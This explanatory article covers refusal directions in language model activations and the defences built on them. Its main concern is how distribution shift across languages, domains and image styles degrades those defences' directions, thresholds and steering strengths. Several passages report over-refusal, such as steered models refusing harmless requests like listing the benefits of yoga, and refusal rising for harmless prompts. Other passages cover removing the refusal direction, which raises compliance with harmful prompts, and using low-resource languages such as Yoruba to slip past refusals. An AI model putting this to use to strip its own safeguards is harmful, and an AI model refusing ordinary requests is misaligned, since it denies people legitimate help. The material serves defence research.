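# How refusal directions shift with new languages, domains and image styles, and what re-calibration costs

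## What is a refusal direction, and how is a defence calibrated on one?

A refusal direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations along which harmful requests differ, on average, from harmless ones. Chat models learn in training to refuse harmful requests, and in 2024 researchers reported that in many open models this behaviour depends largely on one such direction. Several defences now use this idea or a closely related one, and they don't require retraining the model. A developer runs the model on some example prompts, computes a direction from the activations, and stores it. Each time the model runs after that, the developer's software adds the direction to the activations, subtracts it, or measures how far the activations lie along it.

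The example prompts form the calibration set. It often has only a few dozen or a few hundred prompts, mostly in English and mostly about a familiar list of crimes. People who later use the model write in other languages, ask about other things and attach pictures. It is not obvious whether the stored direction still works on their prompts.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which represent each token by a long list of numbers, its activations, and pass that list through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. Write $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at token position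 $i$ on entry to layer $l$. One layer then does this:

$$\mathbf{u}_i = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}_l\big(\mathbf{x}_1^{(l)}, \ldots, \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}\big), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \mathbf{u}_i + \text{MLP}_l(\mathbf{u}_i)$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, which gives $\mathbf{u}_i$, and the MLP, a small neural network, then processes each position separately. Layers add to the stream without overwriting it, so later layers can still use what earlier ones added. A person can also add a vector to the stream at a middle layer to change the model's behaviour while it runs, which is called steering.

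Vision-language models work the same way, except that an extra component turns the image into vectors, which the same layers process alongside the text tokens.

The choice of token at which to read activations matters. Chat software wraps each request in a template, whose post-instruction tokens mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. At these tokens, the model has processed the whole request but has not yet generated any of its answer. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for finding refusal directions automatically, gives two reasons for reading activations there: they carry less of the request's specific content, and they reflect the model's state as it prepares its first word.

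### The difference in means

The usual estimate is very simple. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and average the activations at one layer and one token position. Do the same with harmless prompts. Subtract:

$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$$

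$D_{\text{harmful}}$ and $D_{\text{harmless}}$ are the sets of harmful and harmless prompts, and $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation on prompt $t$. The vector $\mathbf{r}$ points from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average activation on harmful ones, and its length is the distance between them.

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and the average was (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The direction is the difference between these averages, (4, 0), where the second number cancels because it is the same in both. A new prompt at (4, 7) has a projection of 4 on this direction, much nearer to the harmful average's 5 than to the harmless average's 1. The subtraction keeps any difference between the averages, even one that has nothing to do with harm, which is why the choice of prompts has drawn criticism.

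Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They drew the harmful ones from three public collections of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions with items such as "Describe two benefits of going to college". Later groups have kept the formula but changed the number of prompts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 per class, while Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, use 32.

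### Choosing a layer and a token position

The formula gives a different vector at every layer and position, so one has to be chosen. If the candidates come from the last five positions, as in COSMIC, a 32-layer model gives 160 vectors to choose from.

Arditi and colleagues chose among the candidate directions using a second, smaller set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, none of which had been used to compute the averages. Adding a candidate had to push the model towards refusing harmless prompts, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. They also excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may represent little more than the opening word of a refusal. From the remaining candidates, they chose the one whose removal most reduced refusals of harmful prompts. The search took about an hour for their largest models.

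Generating full answers for every candidate would have been slow, so they used the probability that the reply begins with a typical refusal token, such as the "I" of "I cannot" or the "As" of "As an AI". This works well enough in English, but it ties the choice of layer to English wording, so a group working in another language has to replace the list of tokens. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) does so by querying the model in each language and collecting the openings that mark its refusals. Siu and colleagues compare activations instead of wording. They prefer the vector that makes the activations of steered harmless prompts most resemble those of harmful ones, and vice versa.

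The search selects quite different layers and token positions in different models. Arditi and colleagues took the direction from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B, but from layer 62 of 80 in Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen 72B. The best position was the last token in nine of their thirteen models and the fifth from the end in both Llama-3 models. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* instead fixes its layers in advance, at set fractions of the model's depth.

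### The 2024 finding and its qualifications

The thirteen models came from five families of open chat models and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When Arditi and colleagues added the chosen vector at its own layer while each model read and answered 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B, a Google model, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". To test what the direction does, they also removed it, and the models refused fewer harmful requests. These results are the basis for the title's claim that one direction mediates refusal.

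They called the work an existence proof and said that their way of extracting the direction was probably not the best one. They did not claim that the result holds for larger or proprietary models. They also left open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something like "harm" or "danger". The original demonstration was in English, as *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of model safety across languages, points out.

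Later work has found more than one direction related to refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a cone of directions that control refusal, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds a distinct direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in a reasoning model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions with missing information, and found that the cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of the eleven had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused.

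That last result means two refusal directions can point well apart and still control refusal about equally well. A change in angle therefore doesn't by itself show that a defence has failed.

### How defences use a direction

The plainest defence adds the refusal direction to every prompt:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the residual stream at the chosen layer, $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. An $\alpha$ that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large garbles the text. The direction is added whether or not the prompt is harmful, so the model can also refuse harmless requests. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) steered a small Qwen model this way in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, and it refused to name two countries that use the euro. Joad and colleagues found that all eleven of their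 directions increased both refusal of harmful prompts and over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless ones.

A gate is the obvious remedy. The defence first measures how the current activation lines up with a stored direction, and steers only if the measurement passes a threshold. Lee and colleagues call their version conditional activation steering, or CAST. It uses two vectors, one that recognises harmful prompts and one that causes refusal:

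$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + f\big(\text{sim}(\mathbf{h}, \text{proj}_{\mathbf{c}}\mathbf{h})\big) \cdot \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

The vector $\mathbf{c}$ is the one that recognises, $\text{proj}_{\mathbf{c}}\mathbf{h}$ is the part of the activation that lies along it, and sim is the cosine between that part and the whole activation. The function $f$ is a switch, 1 when the similarity is on the harmful side of the threshold and 0 otherwise. (They extract both vectors by principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation between the two classes, and not by a plain difference in means.)

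They tested the gate on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that were not used to calibrate it. In Hermes 2 Pro, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.0% to 2.4%. In Qwen 1.5 Chat, refusals rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from 0 to 2.2% on harmless ones. These results are good, but the test conditions were favourable because the test prompts had similar sources to the calibration prompts. The harmless prompts in both sets came from Alpaca, and the harmful test prompts came from the benchmark whose 45 categories of harm were used to plan the calibration set. *GAPS* (2026) describes a finer gate that determines separately for each number in the activation vector whether to steer it.

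Defences for vision-language models often work by subtraction. A model that refuses a written request may comply when the same request arrives with a picture, and one account of this is that the picture moves the activations away from the region where the model's text-based refusals operate. The defence tries to move them back. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, compared several methods of this sort. For their main candidate they run each calibration prompt twice, with a benign image and without one, and take the change in the residual stream, $\Delta\mathbf{h}(x)$. The average of these changes over all the prompts, scaled to length one, is the image-conditioning direction $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$. In use, the defence replaces $\mathbf{h}(x)$ with

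$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}(x) = \mathbf{h}(x) - \alpha \, \lVert \Delta\mathbf{h}(x) \rVert \, \hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

and lets the model carry on. The factor $\lVert \Delta\mathbf{h}(x) \rVert$ is the size of the shift that the image causes on this particular prompt, so a prompt that the image moved a long way gets a large correction. With $\alpha$ at 1 the defence is on, and with $\alpha$ at 0 it is off.

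Two older methods in the same comparison subtract different vectors. CMRM gets its direction from text prompts alone, by contrasting those the model refused with those it answered. ShiftDC uses the difference between the shift that attack images cause and the shift that benign images cause.

The refusal direction and the image-conditioning direction come from different contrasts, though they are easy to confuse because defences use both to increase refusal. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful text with harmless text. The image-conditioning direction comes from comparing a prompt that has a picture with the same prompt without it, and the calculation uses no harmless counterpart. Evidence that one direction still works in a new setting is therefore not automatically evidence that the other does.

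### The four things that calibration fixes

Whatever the design, a developer takes up to four things from the calibration set:

- the direction itself
- the layer at which the defence measures or changes activations (and, with it, the token position from which the direction came)
- the strength of the change
- the threshold, if there is a gate.

The groups above settled them in different ways.

| | Prompts behind the direction | Layer | Strength | Threshold |
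|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | 128 harmful, 128 harmless | search on 32 + 32 held-out prompts | the full difference in means | none |
| Joad and colleagues | 32 of each kind | search on held-out prompts | smallest value that gives at least 90% refusal of harmful prompts with over-refusal under a set limit | none |
| Lee and colleagues | 10,000 refusal/compliance pairs for steering; 4,050 harmful and as many harmless prompts for the gate | by hand for steering, by grid search for the gate | by hand | grid search |
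| Yin and colleagues | the same prompts with and without a benign image | three fixed depths per model | the size of each prompt's own shift | median shift in the calibration set (optional gate) |

A strength chosen for one model does not carry over to another. Joad and colleagues used 100 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B, both applied to a direction of length one. Thresholds also depend on calibration. For Hermes 2 Pro, Lee and colleagues ran a grid search that put the gate at layer 7 and opened it when the similarity fell below 0.048. The search chose the layer, the threshold and whether the gate opened above or below it, looking for the best balance between harmful prompts missed and harmless prompts caught by mistake. A different calibration set could have changed any of these choices.

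### When the prompts in use are of another kind

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the prompts a system receives in use and those in its calibration set. The concern is whole classes of prompts that differ from the calibration set in the same way. Every new prompt differs a little from the old ones, and any useful calibration must be able to handle that.

A language shift here means any prompt in a language that the calibration set lacks. It is the cleanest case because a translator can change all of a request's wording while keeping its meaning. What the model learned about refusing in that language also matters. A refusal direction has more refusal behaviour to draw on in a safety-aligned language, one in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests, than in one in which the model mostly complies.

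Domain means the subject of the request. A developer may calibrate on requests about hacking, fraud and assault and then face questions about medicine or law. Harmless requests can also differ from the calibration set. A nurse's question about what dose of a drug is fatal is harmless, but it looks little like Alpaca's question about going to college.

Image style means how a picture looks and how someone made it, apart from what the user asks. A picture can be a photograph, a drawing, a diagram, a screenshot, or typed words saved as an image. FigStep, one of the four attack collections in the audit by Yin and colleagues, uses pictures of text.

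Yin and colleagues calibrated on a single set of safety prompts. In one sentence of their limitations, they write that new languages, domains or image styles may shift the direction, with a "low but non-zero re-calibration cost". Re-calibration here means estimating the direction, layer, strength or threshold again on prompts of the new kind, then testing the result.

They did not test this. The closest check in the audit tested whether the subtraction spoils ordinary answers, using multiple-choice questions about Chinese cultural images and a general English set. It measured only accuracy on harmless questions, so it doesn't show whether the direction moves when the prompts change, or whether the model still recovers its refusals if it does. The sentence's claims about the shift and about the work needed to correct for it are therefore both conjecture.

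That sentence also applies only to the image-conditioning direction. Its symbol stands for the average change that a benign image causes, not for the difference between harmful and harmless text, so a developer whose gate or steering vector comes from the refusal direction cannot infer a "low" cost from it.

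## What exactly can go wrong when the prompts change?

A stored direction and threshold fit the places where the calibration prompts lay in activation space, at one layer. Prompts of another kind can lie elsewhere. Four changes matter, and a new language or subject can bring several of them at once:

- The harmful and harmless averages move together, by the same amount.
- The gap between the averages shrinks.
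- The gap turns, so that harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in a new direction.
- The difference between harmful and harmless prompts appears at another layer.

They need different fixes, and a developer who picks the wrong one can do a lot of work without reducing the errors.

### Why an offset cancels in the direction but not in the threshold

Write $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ for the average activation on harmful prompts and $\boldsymbol{\nu}$ for the average on harmless ones, so that the refusal direction is $\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu} - \boldsymbol{\nu}$. Now suppose that users write in German, and that German adds the same vector $\mathbf{o}$ to every activation. A developer who estimates the direction again on German prompts gets

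$$(\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{o}) - (\boldsymbol{\nu} + \mathbf{o}) = \boldsymbol{\mu} - \boldsymbol{\nu} = \mathbf{r}$$

which is the old direction, length included. The offset has cancelled.

A gate has no second average to subtract, because it measures one prompt at a time. Let $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ be the direction scaled to length one and $\tau$ the threshold, so that the gate opens when $\mathbf{x} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}} > \tau$. For a German prompt the measurement is

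$$(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{o}) \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{x} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}} + \mathbf{o} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Every score moves by $\mathbf{o} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}}$, the part of the offset that lies along the direction, so the correct threshold becomes $\tau + \mathbf{o} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}}$. With the old threshold, the gate opens too often if the shift is positive and misses harmful prompts if it is negative.

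Measuring from a stored centre doesn't correct for an offset in new prompts. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a gate for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The gate computes $(\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{c}) \cdot \mathbf{w}$, where $\mathbf{c}$ is the centre of the prompts used to train the gate and $\mathbf{w}$ is the direction from harmless to harmful, and it opens when the result reaches a threshold. They set the threshold so that the gate would open on at most 5% of the harmless prompts in a development set, and it opened on 4.67% of 500 other harmless English instructions. But $\mathbf{c}$ is fixed, so if new prompts add an offset to $\mathbf{h}$, the score changes by the dot product of that offset with $\mathbf{w}$.

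An offset at right angles to the stored vector still disrupts a gate that uses a cosine, like the one Lee and colleagues built, because the offset changes the activation's length. For example, an activation of (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 with the first axis. Adding 3 on the second axis lowers the cosine to 0.39, though the component along the first axis is unchanged. Lee and colleagues describe their method as highly sensitive to its settings.

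In general the two groups needn't move by the same amount. If harmful prompts move by $\mathbf{o}_H$ and harmless ones by $\mathbf{o}_N$, the new gap is

$$\mathbf{r}' = \mathbf{r} + (\mathbf{o}_H - \mathbf{o}_N)$$

Any shift shared by the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. If the two shifts differ, the component of their difference that points opposite to $\mathbf{r}$ shortens the gap between the means, and the component perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$ rotates it.

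### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, activations have two coordinates, and each group of prompts is normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of 1 along each axis. In the calibration set, harmless prompts average (0, 0) and harmful ones average (4, 0), so the direction runs along the first axis. The developer sets the threshold halfway, at 2. Each average is two standard deviations from the threshold, so the gate falsely flags 2.3% of harmless prompts and misses 2.3% of harmful ones.

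Here are those error rates after the averages change, when the developer keeps the old direction and threshold, replaces only the threshold, or replaces both.

| | Harmless, harmful averages | Old direction, old threshold | Old direction, best threshold | New direction, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration set | (0, 0), (4, 0) | 2.3% false alarms, 2.3% misses | 2.3% each | 2.3% each |
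| Common offset of +1.5 | (1.5, 0), (5.5, 0) | 31% false alarms, 0.02% misses | 2.3% each | 2.3% each |
| Common offset of −1.5 | (−1.5, 0), (2.5, 0) | 0.02% false alarms, 31% misses | 2.3% each | 2.3% each |
| Shrunken gap | (0, 0), (1.6, 0) | 2.3% false alarms, 66% misses | 21% each | 21% each |
| Turned gap | (0, 0), (2.4, 3.2) | 2.3% false alarms, 34% misses | 12% each | 2.3% each |

With the common offset of +1.5, the harmless average is only half a standard deviation below the threshold, and 31% of harmless prompts land above it. The two groups are still the same distance apart, so moving the threshold to 3.5 brings both error rates back to 2.3%, and re-estimating the direction would not improve on that. With the offset of −1.5, 31% of harmful prompts fall below the threshold and get through, and moving it to 0.5 restores the same error rates.

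This kind of failure is easy to overlook because AUROC, a popular measure of detectors, doesn't register it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding 1.5 to every score doesn't change the ranking, so in the example AUROC stays at 0.998 while false alarms increase thirteenfold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate jailbreak detectors, therefore checks separately whether a threshold set on one collection of harmless prompts keeps its intended false-alarm rate on another. Something close to a pure offset does occur in practice. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a direction for detecting compliance separately in each of 20 subject domains and tested each direction in all the other domains. Average AUROC fell only from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943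 across domains. A threshold set for 5% false alarms gave a median of 7% in other domains, but in the worst twentieth of domain pairs the rate reached 26 to 31% or more.

The shrunken gap is harder to fix. The harmful average has dropped to 1.6, below the old threshold, so the gate misses about two thirds of harmful prompts. The best threshold is now 0.8, halfway between the new averages, but it still misclassifies 21% of each group because each average is only 0.8 standard deviations away. Estimating the direction again returns the first axis, which the developer already had, and any other direction would capture less of the gap with just as much scatter. So no re-calibration at that layer can repair the loss. The lowest achievable error depends on the separation, which is the gap relative to the spread. If the gap stayed at 4 and the spread grew to 2.5, that error would again be 21%.

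The spread of real activations differs from axis to axis, so a classifier that takes the spread into account can sometimes do a little better than the plain difference in means. But it can't recover a difference that the activations don't contain. In one measured example, from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, the direction in some languages was roughly parallel to the English one, but harmful and harmless prompts were less distinct.

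With the turned gap, the harmful average is at (2.4, 3.2). It is still 4 from the harmless average, but the line between them now has a cosine of 0.6 with the old direction. The gap along the first axis is only 2.4, so a gate that uses only that axis and keeps its old threshold misses 34% of harmful prompts. Moving the threshold to 1.2 lowers both error rates to about 12%. Re-estimating the direction works better, because the gap along the new line is the full 4 and a threshold at its midpoint returns both error rates to 2.3%. After a smaller turn, to a cosine of 0.9, the old gate with its old threshold would miss only 5.5% of harmful prompts.

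The old gate alone can't show whether the gap has shrunk or turned, because in both cases harmful prompts score lower than they should and AUROC falls (to 0.87 and 0.96 in the example). *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes a real case of this ambiguity. Five detectors trained on activations had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad set of prompts, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on a set of closely matched ones. Even with a new threshold chosen on matched prompts, error rates were 0.229 to 0.329, so a common offset can't be the whole explanation. A turn remains possible because the detectors kept their old directions, and the paper does not identify the cause. To check for a turn, one can estimate a new direction on some labelled prompts and test it on others. If the errors go away, the gap had turned.

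If the harmful and harmless averages are no longer well separated at the layer the gate reads, the signal may still exist at another layer. Suppose the new averages are 0.4 apart at layer 15, where the gate reads, but 4 apart at layer 20. No adjustment at layer 15 will help, so the developer has to repeat the search over layers, then estimate a direction and a threshold at the layer it selects. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports such a shift in one Qwen model. The calibrated layer was 30, but alignment with the English direction peaked at about layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. A later signal can also require changes to the steering, because the software must measure the signal before it steers. If the signal now forms after the steering layer, the developer has to steer later as well or run each prompt twice.

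When several changes occur together, re-calibration starts with the layer, then moves to the direction and finally the threshold, because a direction is specific to a layer and a threshold is a position along a direction.

### Defences that steer every prompt

A defence without a gate has no threshold that an offset could make inaccurate. But it relies on the model's later layers to turn the steered activation into a refusal or an answer, and those layers may have something like a threshold of their own.

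To extend the example to steering, suppose that the model refuses whenever the first coordinate passes 2 at the steering layer, though real models are less tidy. With a common offset of −1.5, the harmful average is 2.5 and the model answers 31% of harmful prompts. Adding 1.5 to every prompt puts both groups back where they were, so changing the steering strength corrects the offset here, as a new threshold would for a gate. With an offset of +1.5, the model already refuses too many harmless prompts, and adding more of the refusal direction makes that worse. The later layers may instead respond to a prompt's position relative to others in its own language, in which case a common offset has no effect and the old strength is still right. Which of these holds can't be determined from the formula, only by checking the model's answers.

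When the gap between harmful and harmless prompts shrinks, this kind of defence can look successful to a developer who measures only whether refusals of harmful prompts recover. Adding 2.4 to every prompt lifts the harmful average from 1.6 to 4, and the model again refuses 97.7% of harmful prompts. But it also raises the harmless average to 2.4, and the model now refuses 66% of harmless prompts. Adding the same vector to everything leaves the distance between the groups unchanged, so stronger steering catches more harmful prompts only by refusing more harmless ones. Even without any shift, Zhang and colleagues found that steering every prompt raised refusals of harmless instructions from 5.33% to 10.67%, against 5.40% with the gate, and lowered the rated usefulness of the answers from about 92 to 87 out of 100. *Genesis Steering* (2026), on the choice of data for steering vectors, cites evidence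 from Braun and colleagues that the separation between the two sets of prompts predicts how well steering works.

If the gap has turned and refusal now depends on position along the new line, the old vector pushes partly sideways. Adding (4, 0) moves an activation by 2.4 along the new line and by 3.2 at right angles to it. The developer could multiply the strength by 1.67 to get the full push along the new line, but this increases the sideways movement by the same factor and raises the risk of garbled text. Using a new direction avoids the sideways movement. The outcome is harder to predict when the signal has moved to another layer, because a vector added at the old layer continues through the residual stream and may still reach whichever later layer produces the refusal.

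Some interventions set the coordinate along the refusal direction to a chosen value instead of adding to it, and for these an offset matters in yet another way. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that erasing the coordinate, which sets it to zero, leaves the model at an unpredictable level of refusal, because zero is just wherever the origin happens to be. The method it proposes removes the coordinate and puts in the harmless average, plus a chosen multiple of the refusal direction:

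$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \text{proj}_{\mathbf{r}}(\mathbf{v}) + \text{proj}_{\mathbf{r}}(\boldsymbol{\nu}) + \alpha\mathbf{r}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0, the steered activations have the harmless average along $\mathbf{r}$, and with $\alpha$ at 1 they have the harmful one. Steering this way made the effect more uniform in Llama 3 and stopped a second model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, from producing nonsense. But the reference point $\boldsymbol{\nu}$ comes from the calibration set. If a new kind of prompt shifts both averages on the first axis by +1.5, to 1.5 and 5.5, the method still sends prompts to 0 or 4. Measuring the harmless average again fixes this, and the direction can stay the same.

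### Why the image-conditioning direction is partly protected

The image-conditioning direction is an average of each prompt's own shift, $\Delta\mathbf{h}(x)$. Write $\mathbf{p}(x)$ for everything the prompt contributes on its own, including its language and subject, $\mathbf{d}$ for what a benign image adds to any prompt, and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ for whatever arises only when this prompt meets an image. Then

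$$\Delta\mathbf{h}(x) = \big[\mathbf{p}(x) + \mathbf{d} + \mathbf{k}(x)\big] - \mathbf{p}(x) = \mathbf{d} + \mathbf{k}(x)$$

The image-conditioning direction compares each prompt only with itself, so each prompt's own contribution cancels. This cancellation is stronger than the one in the refusal direction, which works only if harmful and harmless prompts share the same offset. If a developer took harmful prompts in English and harmless ones in German, the refusal direction would include the difference between the languages, but the image-conditioning direction would not.

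The remaining term, $\mathbf{k}(x)$, is the interaction. Suppose a text-only prompt lies at (2, 1) and adding a picture moves it to (2, 4), a shift of (0, 3). Translating the text-only prompt adds 5 on the first axis, which puts it at (7, 1). If language and image don't interact, the picture still shifts the prompt by (0, 3), to (7, 4). If they do interact, the picture might move it to (9, 3) instead. That shift is (2, 2), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the original shift, so the stored direction no longer matches it.

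We should expect some interaction, because each layer computes its contribution from everything already in the stream, and attention lets the text tokens draw on the image. A question about pills plausibly draws more on a photograph of pills than a question about income tax does. On one model and layer, Yin and colleagues found that individual prompts' shifts had an average cosine of 0.679 with the mean shift, so a sizeable part of each shift was specific to the prompt. If these prompt-specific parts vary at random, they largely cancel when averaged over many prompts, but a part shared by all prompts in one language would remain and rotate the direction.

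Changes in the length of the shift matter little to the subtraction, because it scales with that length, but they affect the optional gate. If pictures move Thai prompts further than English ones, more Thai shifts exceed the calibration median and the gate opens more often.

A more basic limit is that removing an image's effect can, at best, return the activation to where it would be for the same request without the image. Yin and colleagues tested on prompts that the model refuses as plain text. In a language where the model answers the plain-text request, removing even a perfectly estimated image-conditioning direction would not make it refuse.

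### A direction that moves and a direction that stops working

Re-estimating the refusal direction on new prompts can give a different direction even when the old one still controls refusal. Joad and colleagues similarly found eleven different directions that all controlled it. The estimate is a difference in means that reflects how the harmful and harmless prompts differ, while steering depends on how later layers respond. If the new harmful prompts are longer or more technical than the harmless ones, the estimated direction includes that difference, which may have no effect on refusal in the later layers. When the gap between the means is small, sampling noise alone can also change the estimated direction substantially. Ivanova found that the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one at the calibrated layer, with a cosine of about −0.01. Yet adding the English direction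 to Bashkir prompts cut compliance with harmful requests from 88% to 41%, while the direction estimated from Bashkir had no reliable effect in any language she tested.

A gate can also fail when the refusal direction hasn't changed. If the gap between harmful and harmless prompts shrinks, the re-estimated direction is parallel to the old one (cosine of 1), but the gate built on it misses most harmful prompts.

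A newer direction is also not always better. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate steering direction at each of the first five tokens of the chain of thought. The fourth token's direction hardly improved safety, even though unsafe reasoning was easier to detect there than at earlier tokens. When they applied the third token's direction at the fourth, most of the benefit came back, so the fourth token was still a good place to steer, but the direction estimated there was poor. That experiment changed the token position, not the language or subject, but a developer who re-calibrates on a few dozen new prompts can also end up with a poor estimate. It is therefore worth testing both the old and new directions on prompts that neither estimate used.

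## Does a direction calibrated in English hold in other languages?

In languages where the model already refuses harmful requests reliably, a direction estimated from English prompts controls refusal nearly as well as it does in English. In languages where the model answers most harmful requests, the English direction works only partly, and a direction estimated from the language itself tends to work worse. Thresholds and steering strengths carry over less well than the direction does.

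### PolyRefuse

The main evidence comes from *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., NeurIPS 2025), which used Google Translate to translate Arditi et al.'s English prompts into 13 other languages. The dataset, PolyRefuse, covers seven writing systems and has 572 harmful test prompts per language. Because the requests are the same in every language, any difference in refusal comes from the language or from translation errors, not the subject.

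They began by measuring how often three models answer the harmful prompts when nobody intervenes. They translated each answer back into English, and WildGuard, an open classifier, labelled it as a refusal or as compliance. These are the compliance rates, in per cent:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
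| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Yoruba is far from all the other languages, but Wang and colleagues use the term "safety-aligned" loosely. They highlight rates above 10%, which on Qwen include those for German, Chinese and Thai, yet they later treat these three languages as safety-aligned.

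They then estimated a refusal direction in one language and tried removing it and adding it on harmful prompts in the others. Arditi and colleagues had used the same two interventions in English.

Removing the English direction raised compliance substantially in every language, in models from four families (Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2). Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction did the same, bringing compliance close to or above 90% in all the other safety-aligned languages. The Japanese, Korean and Russian directions also transferred well. The Yoruba direction transferred poorly, though it did best in Gemma, the model that refuses most in Yoruba. Refusals in Yoruba still depend partly on the English direction, since removing it from Gemma raised Yoruba compliance from 57% to 87%.

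Adding a direction from English, German or Thai brought compliance close to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba the English direction roughly halved Gemma's compliance, to 28%. This test used only harmful prompts, so it didn't measure whether a model steered with the English direction would still answer an ordinary question in Thai.

### Parallel directions and weaker separation

Wang and colleagues explain the transfer geometrically. They compared each language's refusal direction with the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts in every other language, at every layer and post-instruction token. The cosines were consistently high around the layer and token the direction came from (about layer 12 in Llama, 15 to 19 in Qwen and 19 to 23 in Gemma). This suggests that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts changes little among these languages.

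It does become less distinct. They measured this with the silhouette score, which for one prompt is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other prompts in its own group and $b$ the average distance to the prompts in the other group. The score for a language is the average over all its prompts. It is near 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

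| | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.218 | 0.227 | 0.241 | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.389 | 0.241 | 0.196 | 0.214 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.306 | 0.288 | 0.283 | 0.276 | 0.230 |

English has the highest score on all three models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that weak separation is a key reason why harmful requests get through in other languages. Differences among the other languages don't fit that explanation well. Yoruba scores above German on Llama and Qwen, yet Llama answers 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Korean also scores above German on Llama (0.253), but its compliance rate is 29%. Gemma has the lowest Yoruba score of the three models, so the explanation would predict the highest Yoruba compliance, but Gemma has the lowest.

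The paper attributes the high silhouette scores for Yoruba to a group of harmful prompts that is compact but poorly separated from the harmless ones. Another possible reason is that the silhouette score depends only on distances between prompts. If every Yoruba prompt moved the same distance towards the harmless side, the model might stop refusing, but the score wouldn't change. The score also uses all of the thousands of dimensions, while refusal may depend on only a few.

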